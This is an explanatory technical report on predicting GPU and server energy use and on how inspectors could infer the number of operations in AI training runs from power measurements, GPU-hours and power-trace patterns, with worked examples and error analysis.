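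Cooling can also affect energy use directly. *Wattchmen* (Tran, Maiterth and colleagues, 2026) found that water-cooled V100s in the Summit supercomputer used 12% less energy than air-cooled V100s in another cluster on the same five programs. Cooler chips leak less current, which probably explains some of the saving. But the GPUs were in different systems with different sensors, so cooling may not explain all of it.

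### Predicting energy from instructions

Tran and colleagues built Wattchmen to predict how much energy a program will use on a GPU. It starts from a table of the energy used by each type of instruction, such as an addition, a tensor-core multiplication or a read from memory.

Researchers can't measure these energies one at a time because no program consists of a single type of instruction. Even a loop meant only to add numbers has to count its repetitions and jump back to the start. In one of Wattchmen's test programs, for example, 58% of the instructions are the type being tested and 40% are a different addition instruction.

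Wattchmen solves this problem with a system of equations. Suppose a loop with two additions and two multiplications uses 10 nanojoules, and a loop with two additions and four multiplications uses 16. The two extra multiplications account for the difference of 6 nanojoules, so each one uses 3. That leaves 4 nanojoules for the two additions in the first loop, or 2 each. Wattchmen does the same with 90 test programs and 90 types of instruction:

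1. It runs each program five times, for three minutes each time, so that the GPU's power and temperature settle. The GPU cools for a minute after each run.
2. It subtracts the power the GPU draws when idle, and the extra power it draws when it is switched on and ready but doing no work.
3. It counts how many instructions of each type the program executed.
4. It finds the 90 energies that best explain the remaining energy of all 90 programs, without allowing any of them to be negative.

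Tran and colleagues took the solution's perfect fit to all the test programs as support for simply adding up the energies. This support is weak, because 90 equations with 90 unknowns normally have an exact solution whether or not the energies add up. The perfect fit shows only that none of the energies in that solution was negative.

Predicting the energy of new programs is a better test. Wattchmen profiles the program to find its running time, instruction counts and cache hit rate. It then multiplies each instruction count by that instruction's energy in the table and adds the baseline for the whole running time. If the table lacks an instruction, Wattchmen uses the value for a similar one or the average for its category. On the A100, these substitutions raised the share of instructions it could account for from 70% to 93%.

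Tran and colleagues tested Wattchmen on 16 workloads, including matrix multiplications, small neural networks and scientific simulations. The table shows the mean error, the average percentage difference between predicted and measured energy, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low.

| Model | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wattchmen | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Guser | 25% | not tested | not tested |
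| AccelWattch | 32% | not tested | not tested |

The GPU's own sensor supplied both the measured energies and the data for the table. A sensor that always reads 5% high would therefore not affect these errors, but it would inflate every prediction by 5%.

Guser multiplies a test program's peak power by its running time. It does not separate out baseline power or the energy used by supporting instructions, so it tends to overestimate the energy of each instruction. Its code is not public, so Tran and colleagues applied its method to their own test programs.

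AccelWattch's 32% error was twice what its developers had reported for the same model of GPU. They had calibrated it on a V100 with a 250-watt limit and a maximum clock of 1,417 MHz, while Tran and colleagues used one with a 300-watt limit and a 1,530 MHz maximum. The error was largest for matrix multiplications, partly because AccelWattch underestimated the energy of matrix and memory instructions. Tran and colleagues tried to recalibrate it for the water-cooled V100s in Summit, but the procedure did not converge and gave zero power for the data caches.

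With its original calibration, AccelWattch had an error of 17% on Summit, close to Wattchmen's 14–15%, but this was luck. It predicted the same energy for both clusters, and Summit's water-cooled GPUs used less than the other cluster's, which brought them closer to the prediction.

Adapting Wattchmen to a new system may take little work. The instruction energies on the two groups of V100s were almost proportional. When Tran and colleagues measured only a tenth of the instructions on Summit and estimated the rest from the table for the air-cooled GPUs, the mean error was 13%, no worse than with the full set of measurements.

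Wattchmen does not account for operand values. Its table has one energy for each type of instruction, so it predicts the same energy for a matrix of zeros as for a matrix of random numbers unless their running times differ. Tran and colleagues' comparison of the features of AccelWattch, Guser and three other approaches does not list operand values either. On the A100, operand values changed energy by a factor of almost two. In power-limit experiments on the H100 and H200, Ujeniya and colleagues found that switching from constant to random data changed power by up to 100 watts. The mean error of 11–12% therefore applies to workloads with ordinary data, and unusual data could make the error much larger.

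Wattchmen also covers only single GPUs, not communication between them. It is less accurate when a program leaves much of the GPU idle. Baseline power accounted for about 80% of the energy in the small recurrent networks, compared with about 40% in the other workloads, and Wattchmen overestimated the energy of the FP16 versions.

### Predicting the power of a server

Newkirk and colleagues took a simpler approach and fitted one curve to the power of entire H100 servers:

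server power = 1.86 kW + β × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the number of operations the model's mathematics requires of each server in one training step, and β is 6.89 kilowatts for language models and 6.28 kilowatts for image networks. The predicted energy of a run is its predicted power multiplied by its length. The mean error was about 11% on the runs used to fit the curve and 5.4% on four others. Two of those four trained the same 70-billion-parameter model as some of the runs used for fitting, so the test was not very demanding.

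The curve is still much more accurate than the manufacturer's ratings. Multiplying the running time by the GPUs' rated power gave a mean error of 27%, and using the server's rated power gave 37%. For the imaginary cluster of 20,000 GPUs, the server rating gives an estimate of 68 gigawatt-hours instead of 49.

Most of the accuracy comes from knowing how long the run lasted. The number of operations per step has little effect on the predicted power, because the curve uses the logarithm of that number. In the measurements, a server training the 13-billion-parameter model performed 64 times as many operations per step as one training GPT-3, but drew only 2% more power. Two runs of the 70-billion-parameter model performed the same number of operations per server per step, but one averaged 5.9 kilowatts per server and the other 7.7.

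This makes the curve almost useless for estimating x from power draw. If a server training a language model draws 7.3 kilowatts, give or take 5%, the values of x at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of more than 400,000.

### Running a prediction backwards

An error in measured energy causes the same percentage error in the estimated number of operations, so a meter that reads 5% too high makes the estimate 5% too high. Measuring in the wrong place causes a larger error. In the earlier example, dividing the building's energy by an energy per operation measured at the GPU board would overestimate the number of operations by at least 58%.

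Prediction errors carry over in a similar way, as long as the type of work is known. If a model predicts 12% too little energy for a program, dividing the measured energy by that prediction overestimates the number of operations by 14%. But 12% is an average, and the error is larger for some programs. Running the work for longer or on more GPUs would not reduce the error, because the same wrong value applies throughout.

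Wattchmen also uses far more information than a power meter provides. It combines 90 instruction counts into one energy total, and many different sets of counts give the same total. With the invented figures above, 20 nanojoules could come from ten additions or four additions and four multiplications. Working backwards from energy therefore requires other evidence of which instructions ran and what data they processed.

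## Inferring the number of operations from measured energy

In principle, inspectors can calculate the number of operations in a training run by dividing the energy it used by the energy per operation. They can measure the energy used to within a few percent, but the energy per operation is much less certain. On an A100, one gigawatt-hour is enough for 1.6 to 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the inspectors know the work used FP16, and for 0.18 to 4.6 × 10^24 if they don't know the number format. The energy per operation probably varies less than this in ordinary training. Two small experiments in 2026 estimated the operations in training runs from power readings, with typical errors of about 5% on one machine and 10–15% on another.

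### The proposal

Baker and colleagues want to use power meters for what they call compute accounting. Inspectors would estimate how much computation a data centre did in total, then check how much of that total the developer's declared work accounts for, ideally all of it.

Their formula for the total is:

operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

To apply it, the inspectors split the run into short intervals, multiply the energy used in each by the operations per joule at that time, and add up the results. Operations per joule is the inverse of energy per operation, so 2 pJ per operation equals 500 billion operations per joule.

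Suppose a chip draws 400 watts for an hour at 500 billion operations per joule, then 200 watts for an hour at 300 billion operations per joule. In the first hour it uses 1.44 million joules and performs 7.2 × 10^17 operations. In the second it uses 0.72 million joules and performs 2.2 × 10^17, for a total of 9.4 × 10^17 operations.

A power meter measures watts but not operations per joule. Baker and colleagues suggest inferring operations per joule from the chip's power draw, temperature and wear, the cooling equipment, and tests on reference chips. They call this relationship complex but think inspectors may be able to model it with small errors for any given workload.

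The inspectors could simplify the problem by assuming that developers run their chips as fast as the power and temperature limits allow, and then work out the clock speed, and from it the voltage. The assumption is reasonable for training, where a faster run saves money. It can fail for a chatbot, because the provider may accept fewer operations per second to reply more quickly.

If the inspectors don't know what kind of work the chips ran, an energy reading may give them only a "menu of options": one number of operations if the chips were training a model, another if they were answering users. The developer would then have to show the results of one of these options, such as a trained model of the right size.

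Energy depends on the number of operations executed, but developers usually declare the number required, so the inspectors also have to convert between the two. Baker and colleagues would multiply the declared number by an agreed ratio of executed to required operations. For a run that recomputes every activation, the ratio is 1.33. If the inspectors instead assumed a ratio of 1, the most cautious choice, a quarter of this run's executed operations would look unexplained even though the developer had declared everything. Banning recomputation would solve this, but Baker and colleagues warn that it would make training substantially less efficient.

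### What one gigawatt-hour can buy

Kimpson and colleagues describe the inspectors' task as an inverse problem, because many workloads can use the same amount of energy. For example, a trillion operations at 2 pJ each use two joules, and so do two trillion at 1 pJ each.

The A100 sweep shows roughly what range of operation counts is consistent with one energy measurement. Its energy-per-operation figures already include baseline power, so the inspectors can divide the measured energy by them directly. A thousand A100s drawing 400 watts each would use one gigawatt-hour (3.6 × 10^12 joules) in about 104 days.

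| What the inspectors know | Energy per operation (pJ) | Operations in 1 GWh | Energy for 10^25 operations (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format unknown | 0.786–19.5 | 0.18–4.6 × 10^24 | 2.2–54 |
| All FP16 | 1.10–2.19 | 1.6–3.3 × 10^24 | 3.1–6.1 |

Both rows assume that the meter measures only the GPUs and that the GPUs spend all their time on large matrix multiplications at a clock speed of about 1,400 MHz. Real training doesn't meet these assumptions, and the differences mostly increase the energy per operation.

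The chip's peak speed can rule out part of the range. If the A100s drew 400 watts throughout, they ran for 2.5 million GPU-hours. At the published FP16 peak of 312 trillion operations per second, they could have executed at most 2.8 × 10^24 operations, so the top of the FP16 range is impossible. The top of the range comes from multiplying zeros, which takes only about 270 watts at the speed Kimpson and colleagues' program reached. This check helps only when the average power is high. At 300 watts, the same energy would run them for 3.3 million GPU-hours, and the maximum would be 3.7 × 10^24, too high to rule out any of the range.

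Changes in the energy per operation during a run don't affect the calculation if the inspectors use an average that gives each operation equal weight. A small share of operations can raise this average a lot if each uses much more energy than the rest. Suppose 95% of a run's operations use 2 pJ each on the tensor cores and 5% use 13 pJ each on the general-purpose units, the figure from Karfakis and colleagues. The average is then 2.55 pJ. Inspectors who assumed 2 pJ for every operation would overestimate the number of operations by 28%.

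Mixed number formats cause a similar problem. In Luo and colleagues' tests on the H800 with random values, each FP16 operation used 0.60 pJ and each FP8 operation used 0.29 pJ. At those rates, one gigawatt-hour is enough for 6.0 × 10^24 operations if all are FP16, or 12.4 × 10^24 if all are FP8. If 80% are FP8 and the rest are FP16, the average is 0.35 pJ and the total is 10.2 × 10^24. The inspectors therefore need to know what share of a run's operations used FP8, not just that the run used it.

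### Ordinary training

The A100's FP16 range spans about a factor of two, mainly because energy use depends on the operand values. Trained weights affect the circuits much as random values do, so the large FP16 multiplications in an honest run probably use about 2.1 pJ per operation. At that rate, one gigawatt-hour would correspond to about 1.7 × 10^24 operations.

The true number is probably lower, because training also uses energy on memory-bound steps and on waiting, which the sweep did not test. In the earlier example based on GB200 measurements, waiting raised the energy per operation by 8% when it took a fifth of each step, and by 32% when it took half. If the same percentages applied to an A100 at 2.1 pJ, one gigawatt-hour would be enough for 1.6 × 10^24 operations with the 8% increase and 1.3 × 10^24 with the 32% increase, which is outside the FP16 range in the table.

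Typical utilisation figures also suggest that the sweep's values are too low for whole training runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how it fills gaps in its database of AI models, puts utilisation in large training runs at around 30–50%. An A100 that draws 400 watts uses 2.6 pJ per operation at 50% of its FP16 peak and 4.3 pJ at 30%. Inspectors who divided the measured energy by 2.19 pJ, the highest FP16 figure from the sweep, would overestimate the operations by 17% at 50% utilisation and by 95% at 30%. The error would be smaller if the chips drew less than 400 watts on average. Some of the error may also come from recomputation, which uses energy but often does not count towards utilisation.

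Ordinary training should therefore span only part of the energy range that operand values can cause, but memory traffic, waiting and recomputation add further variation. Tests on single matrix multiplications cannot show how large this further variation is, so inspectors would need measurements from complete training runs with known numbers of operations.

### Errors that shrink and errors that don't

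Random meter errors largely average out over a long run. Suppose a meter takes one reading per minute for 90 days, or 129,600 readings, and each is off by about 10% in a random direction. If the errors are independent, the error in the average is 10% divided by the square root of 129,600, or about 0.03%. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ignore random meter noise in their analysis.

A meter that always reads 5% too high will still read 5% too high after 90 days, and averaging over a long run doesn't remove a consistent error in the energy per operation either. Differences between training steps and between thousands of chips tend to cancel out, but a wrong assumption about the number format or the amount of recomputation affects every step in the same direction.

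Temperature can cause either kind of error. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta saw throughput change by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. Over months of training, the warm and cool hours average out. But if the inspectors tested their reference chips in a much cooler building, the resulting error would remain in the final estimate.

### Two estimators tested on training runs

In 2026, a researcher tested whether power readings could predict the number of operations in small training runs. The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with a power limit of 25 watts. The second used two V100s joined by NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs.

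Both estimators start with a formula of this kind:

operations = (energy above idle − a × data moved − b × running time) ÷ c

Here *a* is the energy per unit of data moved to or from memory, *b* is the extra power the machine draws while running any job, and *c* is the energy per operation. The V100 version also subtracts energy for the data sent between the GPUs. The researcher could not measure these constants separately and instead fitted them to training runs whose operation counts were already known. The researcher then used the formula to predict the number of operations in other runs.

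A software tool recorded the shapes of the matrices in each run and calculated the true number of operations from them. The runs trained small language models on random tokens, with different numbers of layers, layer widths, text lengths and batch sizes. The researcher kept only runs in which the GPU was busy at least 80% of the time on average. Monitoring tools report this percentage as "GPU utilisation", and a GPU can reach 80% utilisation while running below 80% of its peak speed.

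On the Jetson, 21 of 26 configurations passed this test. The researcher fitted the formula to 14 of them, predicted the other seven, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The mean error was 4.5%, and the estimates were almost as likely to be too high as too low. Still, 59% of the splits included at least one run whose estimate was off by more than 10%.

The V100 experiment was larger, with 88 configurations recorded ten times each. The researcher again used 200 random splits, fitting on two-thirds of the configurations and testing on the remaining third.

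| Readings used on the V100s | Method | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and traffic between GPUs | formula | 15.1% |
| Power and memory activity | formula | 15.1% |
| Power | formula | 12.9% |
| Power, memory activity and traffic between GPUs | small neural network | 10.4% |

About half of the estimates were off by more than the median error of 10.4%. With all three readings in the formula, the estimates for many configurations were off by more than 20%. The gap between the two machines is only approximate because the V100 figures are medians and the Jetson figure is a mean.

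The formula did better without the memory reading, which is surprising because memory traffic uses energy. This may be partly because the reading showed how often the memory was active, not how many bytes it moved, and the researcher converted one to the other by assuming that active memory always ran at full speed. Extra constants can also fit chance patterns in the calibration runs that don't carry over to new ones. The result does not show that memory traffic is unimportant in general, because all these runs kept the GPUs busy with large amounts of arithmetic.

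The neural network had two layers of 32 units. Its inputs were the three readings, the running time, the average power and several ratios between these quantities. This let it account for differences in energy per operation between types of run, while the formula uses the same value of *c* for all runs.

These errors are probably smaller than inspectors could expect in a real data centre. The researcher calibrated and tested each estimator on the same machine, so if that machine's power sensor read 5% high, the fitted constants absorbed the error. Inspectors would have to apply their constants to other chips and meters. Each experiment also used a single number format, FP32 on the Jetson and FP16 on the V100s, whereas differences in format were the largest source of variation in the A100 sweep. Finally, neither machine had to wait for thousands of other GPUs.

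The number of operations in a large training run may be easier to estimate in one respect. The test models were small, with layers 512 to 2,048 values wide on the V100s, and their matrices varied greatly in size. Small matrices can leave part of a GPU idle, so the energy per operation probably varied more between these configurations than it would between large models that all keep the whole GPU busy.

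Running time may also explain some of the accuracy. The V100 runs all took roughly the same time, and a busy GPU's power often stays within a narrow range. None of the five versions the researcher tried estimated operations from running time alone. Adding one that did would show how much the power readings contributed.

### Information that narrows the range

Knowing the number format is the most valuable. On the A100, this narrowed the range of possible operation counts from a factor of 25 to a factor of two. A developer can declare the format, but the inspectors also need a way to check it.

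The clock speed is the next most useful thing to know. It hardly changed in the A100 sweep, so the FP16 range barely includes the effect of voltage. Kimpson and colleagues assume that voltage varies by about 10% in either direction, which can change the energy by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5. If that is right, the range for FP16 at an unknown clock speed is closer to a factor of three than two.

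A power meter does not measure the chip's clock frequency. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna near the rack might, because circuits give off radio waves at the frequency they switch at. The inspectors could then look up the voltage that the chip uses at that frequency. Alternatively, the chip could report its own clock frequency in a form that the inspectors can trust, or the data centre could fix the frequency as a matter of policy. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of the three methods ready for use.

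The inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work. Developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which inspectors choose random pairs of consecutive checkpoints and repeat the training between them. If training from the first checkpoint produces a model close to the second, the declared training probably took place. The results may not match exactly, because different chips round and add numbers slightly differently.

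Developers would not want to hand over their models and data for this, so Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster", where the inspectors control the chips and the developer controls what information leaves it.

A rerun also measures the energy per operation with the right format, kernels and operand values, so the inspectors would not have to estimate these effects separately. If a rerun gave 2 pJ per operation with an error of 3%, one gigawatt-hour would correspond to between 1.75 × 10^24 and 1.86 × 10^24 operations. An error of 3% is about the difference between the A100s that Kimpson and colleagues compared.

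Nobody has measured how well such a result carries over to a different type of chip, cooling system or firmware version. Kimpson and colleagues assume an error of 0.05 pJ for similar hardware and give 0.2 pJ as an example for chips from different manufacturers. At 2 pJ per operation, these are errors of 2.5% and 10%. The inspectors also have to run the work at the clock speed the developer used. If they don't know it, differences in voltage alone could make their result wrong by a factor of up to 1.5.

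A small trusted cluster can repeat the arithmetic of a run on 10,000 GPUs, but even if its chips are identical, they will not spend the same share of each step waiting. Fernandez and colleagues found that energy per operation rose by about 50% as the number of GPUs increased from 128 to 2,048. The inspectors would need to add the energy used while waiting, which they could estimate from a model of the developer's network or measure on the full cluster.

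Once inspectors can rerun the work, they can also count its operations directly from the code. They can then use the energy reading instead to check whether the declared work accounts for all the energy used. Suppose a developer declares 1.7 × 10^24 executed operations and the inspectors measure 2 pJ per operation in the rerun. The GPUs should have used 0.94 gigawatt-hours. If the meter shows 1.00, about 6% of the energy is unexplained. A meter error of 5% and a rerun error of 3% could account for that, so the inspectors could not conclude that anything else had run.

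All of these estimates work best when the developer is honest. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone only weakly constrain an operator who wants to mislead inspectors.

### Counting chips and hours instead

Inspectors could also estimate operations without measuring energy, using the hardware method from the European guidelines: GPU-hours multiplied by peak speed and utilisation. Researchers already use this method for models whose developers publish few details. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 V100-days. The V100's FP16 peak is 125 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is:

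2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 operations

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and training data when these are public, because the hardware method depends on a guess about utilisation. Utilisation is typically 30–50%, so the top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom, slightly less than the factor of two for FP16 operand values on the A100. Epoch AI puts estimates that depend only on this guess in its most certain category, meaning it is 90% confident that they are within a factor of three of the true value.

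The number format also matters for this method because it determines the peak speed. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100 for one week. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used tensor cores, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four. On the A100, the published peak for INT8 is 32 times that for FP32, so not knowing the format is at least as much of a problem here as when inferring operations from energy.

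Energy gives a better estimate of operations than GPU-hours when GPUs wait and their power falls. In the earlier GB200 example, waiting grew from 20% to 50% of each step. Inspectors who assumed the original utilisation would overestimate the operations by 60% using GPU-hours, but by only 22% using energy.

Energy's advantage over GPU-hours was much smaller in the H100 training runs by Fernandez and colleagues, where power hardly fell as each GPU did less work. An estimate of the operations in the 2,048-GPU run, calibrated on 128 GPUs, would be 59% too high if based on GPU-hours and about 50% too high if based on energy.

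If a GPU's power is constant, estimating operations from its energy use is equivalent to estimating them from its running time. For example, a GPU that always runs at its 700-watt limit uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours every hour, so its energy use can be calculated from its running time. Many training runs spend much of their time close to the power limit, so a power meter may add less to a reliable record of GPU-hours than one might expect from the direct link between energy and computation.

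Inspectors could use meters to obtain that record. Baker and colleagues propose measuring each server's power to tell when its chips are active, then working out how many chip-hours the declared operations should have taken. The meter only has to distinguish active chips from idle ones, so a 5% error hardly matters.

The remaining uncertainty is the utilisation. Suppose a developer declares 1.2 × 10^24 required operations on A100s in FP16, and the inspectors assume a utilisation of 50%. The work should then have taken 2.1 million GPU-hours. If the meters show 2.5 million, about 15% of the time is unexplained, but the developer may have reached a utilisation of only 43%. Baker and colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with payment, since the help would also reveal technical knowledge.

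Using both methods would catch some mistakes that either alone would miss. For example, if the inspectors assumed FP16 but the developer had used FP32, the declared operations would have taken far more GPU-hours and energy than expected. But the two methods share many errors. Recomputing activations, for instance, would raise both the GPU-hours and the energy. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

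### Starting from the building's electricity

All the energy figures so far are for the GPUs alone. Metering a whole data centre takes only a few ordinary electricity meters, but metering individual chips might require a device in each chip's power supply. Baker and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between cost and precision, because inspectors have to subtract the energy used by other equipment from a building's total.

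Epoch AI estimates a building's power by multiplying the rated power of its GPUs by 1.82 to include the rest of the servers, and by 1.08 (for 2025) to include cooling and other building equipment, for a combined factor of 1.97. In the hypothetical H100 cluster from Newkirk and colleagues, the ratio of building power to GPU power was about 1.6 when the GPUs were at their power limits.

The difference comes mainly from the servers. Epoch AI based its factor of 1.82 on the manufacturer's rating for a server with eight H100s, which is well above what Newkirk and colleagues reported even for a stress test. The higher factor is suitable for planning a building's peak power. Using it to convert measured energy into operations would underestimate the operations by 19% if the true ratio was 1.6.

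Epoch AI's page on computing clusters, also titled *Estimation*, describes an even rougher estimate based on power. When Epoch AI knows a cluster's power capacity but not its chips, it sometimes estimates the computing speed from the operations per second per watt of the chips the cluster most likely uses. This estimates what the cluster could do, which may be very different from what it did in a particular month.

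### What the shape of the power trace shows

The total energy of a run doesn't show how its power rose and fell. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, that pattern gives no extra information about the number of operations, because the energy per operation and the baseline can change at any time. But real chips' clocks follow fixed rules and their power can change only so fast, so a model that included these limits might extract more information from the pattern.

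The pattern of power use over time is more useful for recognising what kind of work ran. GPUs in a training job alternate between arithmetic and communication, so their power rises and falls at a fairly steady rhythm. A chatbot's power varies less regularly because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps adding replies to each batch and removing them.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole facility could detect this rhythm. They simulated data centres whose main job was either training, with about one step per second, or answering users. In both cases, several smaller training jobs ran in the background.

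A frequency analysis of the power shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. Steady training produces a narrow peak at the frequency equal to the number of training steps per second. The peak moves during a real run because a hot GPU or a busy network can slow the steps for minutes or hours. The researchers therefore used a tracking method from sonar, which compares the possible paths of the peak over time and picks the most likely one.

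When the operator was not trying to hide anything, the method identified at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings and misclassified inference as training in 1% of cases. The meter needed to take at least two readings per second, which is slow compared with the equipment used in research on single chips.

Kimpson and colleagues also cite two methods that measure closer to the GPU. One uses a very fast current sensor on the GPU's power cables and distinguishes training from other work with 97% accuracy. The other reads the GPU's counters, including power, once a second and identifies training with 98.2% accuracy. Those experiments used real hardware, whereas the facility results come entirely from simulated power. The researchers also had to choose how strongly inference power fluctuates in the simulation, so the 1% error rate might differ in a real data centre. The facility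 method detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other repetitive work can look like training.

An observer who recognises a training run cannot tell from that alone how large it was. At one step per second, a 90-day run has about 7.8 million steps. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the 6PD formula gives 4.2 × 10^17 operations per step if each step processes one million tokens, and 1.7 × 10^18 if it processes four million. The whole run would take 3.3 × 10^24 operations in the first case and 1.3 × 10^25 in the second, and only the second would exceed the European threshold.

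Inspectors could still use the number of steps to check a declaration. If the developer states the model's size and the number of tokens per step, the inspectors can multiply these by the steps they counted and compare the result with the declared total, without knowing the energy per operation. They could then use the energy reading to check the declared tokens per step, since a fourfold difference is larger than the range that remains once they know the number format.
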